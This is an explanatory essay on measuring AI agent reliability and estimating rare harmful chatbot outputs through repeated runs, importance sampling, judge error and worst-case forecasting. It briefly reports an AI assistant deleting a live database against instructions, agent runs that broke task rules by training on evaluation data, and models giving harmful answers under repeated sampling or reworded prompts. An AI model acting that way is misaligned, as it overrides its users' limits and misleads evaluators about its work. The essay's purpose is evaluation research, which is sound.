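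One task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, a component of the web framework Django. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with a plan to "search for" the relevant code, and the other with a plan to "check" it. The "search" run's first command looked inside a single file, whose location the model had guessed correctly, but the run ended with new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. The "check" run searched the whole directory, went through more of the code and produced a working patch.

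Two chatbot answers can give the same fact in different words. But an agent's commands determine what it reads next, so two runs soon work from different information, and once they have made different edits, they are working on different files. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore expect the variance to grow as tasks get longer. That seems likely, but they infer it from this mechanism and did not compare short tasks with long ones. Early differences between runs are often harmless. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five runs, so many different paths must lead to a working patch.

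Agents' results can still vary after rounding differences are removed. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer on the OSWorld benchmark. They ran three of the smaller agents at temperature zero with batch-invariant arithmetic, the method that made all the Feynman answers identical. One of them, OpenCUA, solved an average of 25.9% of tasks per run but only 18.0% in all three runs. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer, where a window may take longer to open or a screenshot may look slightly different. Compared with ordinary sampling, this setup raised the share of tasks solved every time for two of the agents and lowered it for the third.

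Vague instructions mattered more. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, an agent based on GPT-5 solved 57.6% of them in all three runs, up from 45.4%. Some of the apparent randomness therefore comes from uncertainty about what the user wants, which the agent could reduce by asking. However, the researchers used the benchmark's grading script to rewrite the tasks, and ordinary users don't have one.

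### At least once, or every time

Two measures separate what an agent can do from what it does dependably. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Since nobody knows p, evaluators estimate both from repeated runs. Suppose an agent has attempted a task m times and succeeded c times. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates are

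pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

averaged over all the tasks. With six successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to pick two runs. Both failed in 6 of these pairs and both succeeded in 15, so pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on one try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% on all five. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with corresponding figures of 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. On OSWorld, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that a strong agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries (pass@10) but about 36% on all ten (pass^10), so the two figures give very different impressions of the agent.

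### Two agents that both score 60%

One agent might always solve the same 60% of tasks and always fail the rest, while another might have a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

| | All-or-nothing agent | Coin-flip agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on one try | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 60% | 99% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 60% | 8% |
| Standard deviation between rounds of 500 tasks | 0 | 2.2 points |

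A single round cannot distinguish the all-or-nothing agent from the coin-flip agent, because both score about 60%. Repeating ten of the tasks almost certainly can, because the all-or-nothing agent repeats all ten outcomes, while the coin-flip agent has a 0.14% chance of doing so.

A developer can more easily make a safety claim about the all-or-nothing agent. If it fails a task in testing, it will fail that task again, so the developer can find the cause, or exclude that kind of task and claim that the agent succeeds at the rest. The remaining uncertainty is about untested tasks, and more testing reduces it. The coin-flip agent can fail any task, so the developer has no kind of task to exclude. Testing can measure its 40% failure rate very precisely, but a customer who uses it five times still has a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure.

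The all-or-nothing agent's weakness is that its 60% success rate depends on the mix of tasks. If customers bring mostly the kinds it fails, that rate could fall close to zero, while the coin-flip agent would stay at 60% on any mix. A claim about the all-or-nothing agent is therefore only as reliable as the description of which tasks it can do, and someone must be able to tell in advance whether a new task is one of them.

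The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for such a description. A bank would state how autonomously its agent works, in what setting, which kinds of action it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. Each part implies a test that the agent can fail. The claim lapses after a set period, or earlier if the bank makes a material change such as updating the model or adding a tool. The bank cannot make the claim if the agent fails a safety requirement, however well it performs on average.

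Real agents lie between the two extremes. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of success on each task, it would solve only 0.5% of tasks five times out of five. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, it would solve 34.4% five times out of five. It actually solved 15.5%. Devstral-2 was closer to this all-or-nothing pattern. Its figure was 49.1%, compared with 10% for an agent with the same average success rate but an equal chance on every task.

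### How many runs a comparison needs

When a new agent scores 33% and the old one 31%, the difference may be luck. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the experiment, two single rounds of the same agent differ by at least two points about 35% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues use a power analysis to work out how many rounds would settle the matter. If σ is the standard deviation between rounds and Δ is the real difference, each agent needs about

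n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / Δ²

rounds. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the agents are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 rounds per agent. A one-point gain takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 rounds are 18,000 runs for each agent. A gain of five points needs only two rounds.

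Repeating the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance in the runs. If the 500 tasks are a sample of the work an agent will do in practice, the choice of tasks adds its own error. For the all-or-nothing agent, this error has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and reducing it requires more tasks. A ranking can therefore be reliable for these 500 tasks but wrong for a customer's tasks.

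A team that wants to use an agent for one particular job needs to know how much the agent's results vary on that job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this with far more repetition in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They asked agents to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each resulting program on a million flights that no agent had seen, by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148. They tested three agents with two models each, and each combination did the job 52 times, for 312 runs in total.

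All the runs that followed the task's rules beat the starting program, but ranking the agents was much harder. The average scores of the six agent-model pairings lay within 0.0095 of one another, while the standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared three-run averages for two agents using the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling two such agents apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. Switching to a larger model made more difference, but detecting it would still take about 21 runs with each model.

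They then tested the finished programs on flights from the following year. Only a third of the improvement remained, and 33 of 446 rule-abiding programs did worse than the one the agents had started with. The 52 repetitions did not reveal this distribution shift because every run was tuned and scored on flights from the same year.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power judge a system by more than its average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures for AI agents based on four properties from those fields.

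| Property | What the measures compare |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and costs across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Success with and without tool failures, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Stated confidence and actual success: on average, case by case, and in a combined score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

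The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles simulated airline customers who want refunds or changed bookings. Only 26 of its 50 airline tasks were usable, because the rest contained errors. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

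Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs of that task that succeeded. Five successes or five failures out of five score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split 0.04. The all-or-nothing agent would get a perfect score. The coin-flip agent would get 0.04 with very many runs, but 0.23 on average with only five, because a handful of flips often looks more lopsided than the coin is. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the project, four readers independently pointed out the mistake.

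One of the tested agents is close to the imaginary pair. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a success rate of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.80, which is much closer to the consistency of the all-or-nothing agent. A score of 0.80 could arise if three quarters of the tasks had the same result every time and the rest had an average consistency of 0.2.

An agent can also score high on consistency by failing reliably. The weakest agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists an agent with 20.0% accuracy at 0.72 and one with 74.7% accuracy at 0.64. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. Agents generally chose similar types of action in each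 run but took them in a different order.

The robustness results are similarly odd. Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, but some did markedly worse when a user worded the same request differently.

### Whether reliability rises with capability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The tracker's scores only partly support this. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges from 0.69 for the least reliable agent to 0.87 for the most reliable. But the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, so reliability did rise with capability.

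Most of that rise came from predictability, which went from 0.43 for the weakest agent to 0.84 for the most reliable one. The overall score measures predictability with a version of the Brier score, calculated as one minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. This measure can improve even if the agent gets no better at judging its chances of success. An agent that always reports 90% confidence gets 0.32 if it succeeds 16.7% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time. The critics of accuracy may therefore have a better case than their own overall score suggests, because part of the improvement in that score comes from higher accuracy.

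The latest update to the tracker added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all clearly more accurate than earlier models. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Even a single model's consistency can differ greatly between the two benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.61 on one and 0.84 on the other. The update also closed several loopholes that let agents find the GAIA answers, for example in copies on public websites.

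Safety, which is not part of the overall score, improved more. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and most breaches were minor. On τ-bench, the most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a good average. With 26 tasks and five runs of each, their tests could easily miss a failure that rare. They also relied on another language model to judge the breaches.

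Reliability may stop being a separate problem once agents are accurate enough, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan take this objection seriously but think that unsupervised high-stakes work needs a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. They note that agents would reach 100% reliability within three years if it kept rising in a straight line, but they doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

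### Whether agents can tell that they have failed

An agent that fails 10% of the time is much less dangerous if it can flag those failures. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. The ratings measure whether an agent can recognise a failure afterwards, which should be easier than predicting one.

The ratings are well calibrated if tasks rated at 80% succeed 80% of the time, and they discriminate well if successes get higher ratings than failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% after every task is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which results a person should check.

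Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The 15 agents range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, with an 80.0% success rate, scores 0.54, while GPT-5.5 scores 0.74.

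GPT-5.2 scores 0.57 on τ-bench. Its failures fall mostly on the same tasks, which should make them manageable, but its own confidence barely helps to identify them. An operator would have to find the tasks it tends to fail by running each kind several times and recording the results. Until the agent's confidence better separates its successes from its failures, there is little evidence to support a safety case that relies on the agent to hand difficult cases to a person.

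### When a retry helps

Variation between runs can be useful. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. Variation also raises the success rate when retrying is easy and someone can check the result. The coin-flip agent is then clearly the better of the two imaginary agents, since it solves 99% of tasks within five tries while the all-or-nothing agent stays at 60%. Programming often meets these conditions, because a developer can run the agent on a copy of the code, test the result and throw away whatever fails. A person who reviews the agent's work before using it is also a check, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread so widely despite their unreliability.

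However, the pass@k figures assume a perfect check. DeepSWE-preview's 52.9% counts a task as solved if any of the five patches passes the benchmark's tests, but a developer with weaker tests may not know which patch to keep. Suppose a check accepts every correct patch and 10% of the wrong ones, and the developer retries until it accepts something. On a task that the agent solves 34.4% of the time, 84% of the accepted patches will be correct. On a task that it solves 2% of the time, only 17% will be, and more retries would not change that. *SAgE*, the website of the Princeton group behind the twelve measures, lists a separate paper on this limit.

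Choosing the best of several attempts can also favour runs that broke the rules. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, five of them by training on data reserved for evaluation. These ten runs produced the seven highest scores. At that rate, a team that makes ten attempts has a 28% chance of getting at least one such run, and may well select it if it chooses by score alone. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend rejecting these runs before comparing scores. When this was done, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the spread between the six pairings. On the following year's flights, the gain shrank to 0.0022.

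Retrying doesn't help when the first attempt has already done the damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A wrong refund or an email to the wrong person is also hard to take back. When an agent issues refunds by itself, variation can do harm even if each decision looks defensible, because two customers with the same case may get different answers. A company automating this kind of work should look at pass^k, with k set to the number of times it expects to use the agent.

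## Ten thousand answers to each harmful question

The coding agents failed so often that ten runs per task revealed a good deal about them. But a chatbot trained for safety refuses most harmful requests, so ten answers to one of them will usually all be harmless. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 questions from StrongREJECT, a public set of requests that a safe model should refuse, and did not try to trick the models into complying. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. A judge, a language model trained to grade such answers, scored each one from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

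| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' safety ranking also depended on the number of answers per question. Llama-3.1-8B had given harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 answers per question, but to more questions after that.

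A switch like this can happen when one model fails often on a few questions and another fails rarely on many. Suppose model X gives harmful answers to ten questions 10% of the time and never to the rest, while model Y gives harmful answers to 100 questions 0.1% of the time. If each question is asked once, X produces one harmful answer on average and Y produces 0.1. After 10,000 tries at each question, X has failed on ten questions and Y on almost all 100. X does more harm to ordinary users, but a persistent attacker can get harmful answers to more questions from Y.

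### What "the model refuses this request" means

Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers were harmless for 308 of the 313 questions, but for more than 220 of those 308, at least one sampled answer was harmful. A tester who checked only the greedy answers could have wrongly reported that the model refuses these requests.

If a product samples its answers, a claim that it refuses a request should include a probability. The elicitation probability is the probability that a model produces a given behaviour when it samples an answer to one fixed prompt. If none of 10,000 sampled answers is harmful, the rule of three puts the elicitation probability of a harmful answer below 0.03% at 95% confidence. For a single question, about the strongest claim that even this experiment can support is therefore that the model gives a harmful answer fewer than three times in 10,000.

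Whether such a rate matters depends on how many times the question is asked. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a person who asks once will almost certainly get a harmless answer, but someone who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A service that receives the question a million times will give about 100 harmful answers.

The share of questions with at least one harmful answer is a poor substitute for the rate, because it can only rise as the number of tries grows. If a model gives every token a nonzero probability, that share would eventually reach 100%. Discarding very improbable tokens, as Anthropic's product does, changes the rare answers a model gives, so a tester has to copy that setting too.

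Some instability appears with far fewer answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each at a mix of temperatures. Depending on the model, the judge's verdict changed between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Some of these changes came from the judge rather than the model. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm the most stable. Larsen suggests that models answer inconsistently where their training left it unclear what counts as harmful.

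### Counting a few failures in a million answers

The obvious way to measure an elicitation probability p is to draw n answers and count the harmful ones. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

when p is small. To get it down to 10%, np has to be 100, so the tester needs about 100/p answers. For a probability of one in 10,000 that is a million answers, and for all 313 questions it is 313 million per model. At one in a billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a single question takes about 100 billion.

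Most of this effort goes into generating refusals that reveal very little.

Importance sampling avoids much of this waste. The tester draws answers from a variant of the model in which the rare event is common, then corrects for having done so. If P(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, Q(x) is the variant's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from k draws is

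p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

An answer that the variant gives 5,000 times as often as the original counts for only one 5,000th.

Suppose a prompt has two possible harmful answers. The original model gives answer A with probability 0.00008 and answer B with probability 0.00002, for a total of one in 10,000. The variant gives A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, so 100 draws from it contain about 40 A's and 10 B's. The weight of A is 0.00008/0.4 = 0.0002, and the weight of B is 0.00002/0.1 = 0.0002. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, the correct value. Its standard error is 10% of that value, and plain sampling would need a million draws to match it.

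Real savings are much smaller, because no variant is that well matched. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The plain samples give only a rough measure at that level. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 suggest a rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out every question for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer. It therefore supports the method for rates of roughly one in 1,000 and above, and more weakly for one in 10,000. Some of the paper's estimates are far lower, down to five in a trillion, and 10,000 plain samples are too few to check those.

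### When the reweighted estimate can be trusted

The formula is correct on average only if the variant can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues choose their variants to satisfy this condition. But a variant that satisfies it can still be almost useless if it makes some harmful answers common and leaves others rare.

Suppose the variant in the example gives B 50% of the time and A only once in 10,000. In 99% of tests with 100 draws, A never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, five times too low. In the other 1%, A usually appears once with a weight of 0.8, and the estimate is 80 times too high. The average over many tests is exactly right, but a tester normally runs only one. That tester would see about 50 harmful answers with identical weights and no sign that anything was wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own method, stable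 weights among the observed answers cannot show that the variant has covered the unobserved ones.

Long answers make the problem worse, since an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model's probability is 10% higher than the variant's at each of 100 tokens, the weight is about 14,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested Angell's estimator on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate. Averaged over five repetitions, its estimates were off by about 31%, 44% and 129% on three categories of harmful question. The true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that plain sampling with the same number of samples would probably have done better. These results are weaker evidence against the method than they appear, because the variant in Liu's runs gave harmful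 answers about as rarely as the original model did, so reweighting could help little. They do show that the saving depends on finding a good variant, which is an assumption behind the 10-to-20-fold figure.

Liu and colleagues propose a method that samples only from the original model, without a variant. It pauses at intervals, copies the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event, and discards some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the weight of the answer it was copied from, so the total stays correct. In the same test, the method's errors were 14% to 26%.

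This method also stays more accurate if the definition of harm changes later. With a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of toxic text, then loosened the threshold for "toxic" and reused the old samples. The error of Angell's estimator rose from 3% to 58%, because its variant had concentrated on text that was toxic by the old definition. A developer who revises its harm policy may therefore have to repeat the sampling as well as the grading.

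Yang and colleagues tested their estimator on harmless events, such as whether a particular word appears in a short text, whose probabilities they could calculate precisely down to one in a billion. With 128 draws per estimate, 95% of the estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of 15 of the truth. Setting up each variant first took 38,400 texts. A factor of 15 is a good result for a one-in-a-billion event, but a certificate for events this rare should give an order of magnitude rather than a percentage.

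Angell's method needs access to a model's weights, so outside testers cannot apply it to most commercial models, although the developers could. The five models in the study were small and answered single questions without reasoning at length first, so we cannot infer a large commercial model's rates from this table. Even two models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, differed by a factor of four in the share of questions that eventually produced a harmful answer.

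### A framework from physics

Physicists and chemists have used simulations to estimate the probabilities of rare events for decades. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt these methods into a general procedure in which researchers define a rare event by a numerical score, estimate its probability, and then study examples of it. They demonstrate the procedure on the readability of children's stories generated by a model with 8 million parameters.

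Their method also samples from altered distributions and reweights. If φ(x) is the score of a text, the altered distribution is proportional to

e^(−λφ(x)) · P(x),

where λ sets how strongly the sampling favours low scores, or high ones if λ is negative. To draw from it, the program takes a story, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It then keeps or discards the result by a rule that favours the wanted scores. Dorman and colleagues combine samples from many values of λ with ordinary ones, and compute confidence intervals by resampling whole simulations.

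According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study texts that the model would produce about once in 100 trillion. In the error analysis, however, doubling the length of the simulations changed some estimates for the rarest texts by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

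In its basic form, this approach needs only the model's text, so it could be used on some commercial systems. But it needs a score that rises gradually towards the event, because a verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their word events, it found none with a probability below about one in 100,000, though it was a rival to their own method and they gave it a limited budget.

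The search had found weaknesses in the readability formula. Many of the "hardest to read" stories were a nonsense syllable repeated dozens of times, which the formula treats as one very long word.

### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

A judge of harmful answers has weaknesses too, and they matter most when real harm is rare. Let f be the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags and s the share of harmful answers that it catches. If the true rate of harm is p, the judge flags on average a share of

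f + (s − f)p.

With f at 1% and s at 90%, a true rate of one in 10,000 is measured as 1.01%, about a hundred times too high, and more than 99% of the flagged answers are harmless. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend a correction from medical testing, which solves the formula for p and estimates f and s from answers that people have graded.

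This works well for common failures. But when the rate is one in 10,000, an error of about 0.001 percentage points in f causes a 10% error in p, and measuring f that precisely would require people to judge more than 100 million harmless answers. Having people read every answer the judge flags, about 100 in every 10,000, takes far less work. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harmful answers the judge missed.

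*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same formula to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags. To certify that a model gives fewer than one harmful answer in 1,000, a tester would have to show that this judge flags less than 1.09% of its answers. The judge would flag 1.00% even if the model never gave a harmful answer, so a small error in f could decide whether a model passes.

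Counting the questions with at least one harmful answer is especially sensitive to judge errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer on 63% of the questions, even for a model that always refused. Angell's results make a uniform error of that size unlikely, because the judge flagged answers on only 17.9% of the questions for Olmo-3-7B. Even if all those flags were wrong, the judge's error rate on Olmo's answers would be about one in 50,000, too low to explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. But judges probably make more mistakes on partly compliant answers than on plain refusals, and some models give more partly compliant answers than others.

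*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 answers that the same StrongREJECT judge had flagged, and human graders considered many of them harmless. Most came from attacks that distort prompts. Some of these attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per question, and each attempt is another chance for the judge to flag a harmless answer. On a balanced selection of these answers, other automated judges did little better than chance on average. This test is harder than Angell's plain questions because one judge had already flagged every answer in it as harmful.

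Judge errors can also create apparent differences between models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examines a published comparison of two models on the 313 StrongREJECT questions. The automated grades differed significantly between the models (p ≈ 0.004). After human checking, the safety scores were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Importance sampling magnifies the effect of mistaking a harmless answer for a harmful one. In the example with 100 draws, harmless answers make up almost all of the original model's output but only half of the variant's, so each has a weight of about 2, compared with 0.0002 for a harmful answer. Wrongly flagging one refusal as harmful would add 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true probability.

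### The same question in other words

Even if an estimate is precise and the answers behind it were judged correctly, it applies to only one wording of a question. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 questions, none meant to get around refusals. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one question, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

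Picking the highest of 25 estimates partly selects for estimates that happen to be too high, so Angell and colleagues drew 100 fresh answers to each of 100 questions, in the original wording and in the worst rewording. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions that produced a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61%, and with Phi-4 from 5% to 31%. Most of the effect is therefore real, although a few rewordings may have changed the meaning slightly. Wording also affects whether models refuse harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) assembles about 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how often a model accepts one phrasing and refuses a close paraphrase.

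For a tester, a new wording is a small distribution shift. With m wordings and k answers to each, the variance of the estimated average rate is

σ²/m + v/(mk),

where σ² is the variance of the rates between wordings and v is the average variance of a single answer at a fixed wording. If the total number of answers, mk, is fixed, the second term stays the same, and the first shrinks only when the tester adds wordings.

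Suppose one wording in 25 produces harmful answers 20% of the time and the others never do, so the average rate is 0.8%. A tester who collects all 10,000 answers from one randomly chosen wording has a 96% chance of seeing no harm, and in that case would report an upper bound of 0.03%. A tester who collects one answer to each of 10,000 wordings would see about 80 harmful answers and estimate the average to within about 11%.

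The same pattern appears across different prompts. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 5,694 prompts five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate run. The average rate of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to measure the average but missed half of the prompts now known to fail. Some of the new failures are probably false alarms, since the judge that rated the answers agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 answers.

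Testers can narrow the search for the missing prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a simple model on the wording of the prompts and the results of the first five answers, and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of that ranking contained a quarter of the failures that the longer run later found. Picking the prompts most similar in meaning to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well.

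## Forecasting failures at a scale larger than the test

When a developer tests 1,000 prompts and users then send 100,000, the most dangerous prompt will almost certainly be one that no tester tried. Importance sampling can't be used on that prompt, because it estimates how often a known prompt produces a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to predict how dangerous the worst of the 100,000 prompts would be from the results on the 1,000. The gap is usually wider in practice, since test sets contain hundreds or thousands of prompts and deployed models process billions of queries a day.

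Counting failures in a test gives only a loose bound on failures at a larger scale. By the rule of three, 1,000 prompts without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence, which still allows about 300 failures in 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, also measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a failure. Two prompts that both produced a refusal may have elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a trillion. The highest of these probabilities give an idea of how quickly the maximum rises as more prompts arrive.

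### Extending a line past the end of the test

The tester first converts each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. A probability of one in a million scores −2.63, and a probability of 50% scores 0.37. The tester then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to them,

ln S = aψ + b,

where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in n exceeds:

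ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The last step converts this score back into a probability. On this scale, a straight line means −ln p shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the top 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

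| How rare the prompt is | −ln p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. The same line gives the share of prompts above any chosen threshold, for example 1 in 10,000 for a threshold of 0.2%. It also gives the chance that at least one of the 100,000 prompts, each asked once, produces the behaviour. That chance is about 12% here, much higher than for the worst prompt alone, because thousands of slightly risky prompts add to it.

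The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel, ln S becomes a straight line at the top end. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel because trying more prompts is a kind of search, like model training, where the loss falls as a power of the computing effort. This analogy doesn't prove that the line is straight, so that has to be tested with data.

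The forecast can also depend heavily on a few measurements. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt in the example had a probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt would be 0.03% instead of 1.7%, so a tenfold change in one measurement changes the forecast fiftyfold. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. They give no margin of error with a forecast.

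### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, all designed to get instructions out of the target model. The targets were two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. For each prompt, the researchers computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model and works even for probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. They split the prompts into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, and compared the worst case forecast from the test sets with the actual worst case in the deployment sets.

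Of the forecasts from 900 test prompts to 90,000 deployment prompts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings, with tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% that missed must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These errors matter less than their size suggests, because many of the probabilities were tiny, and confusing one in 10²⁰ with one in 10²⁴ has no practical consequences. Increasing the test size from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

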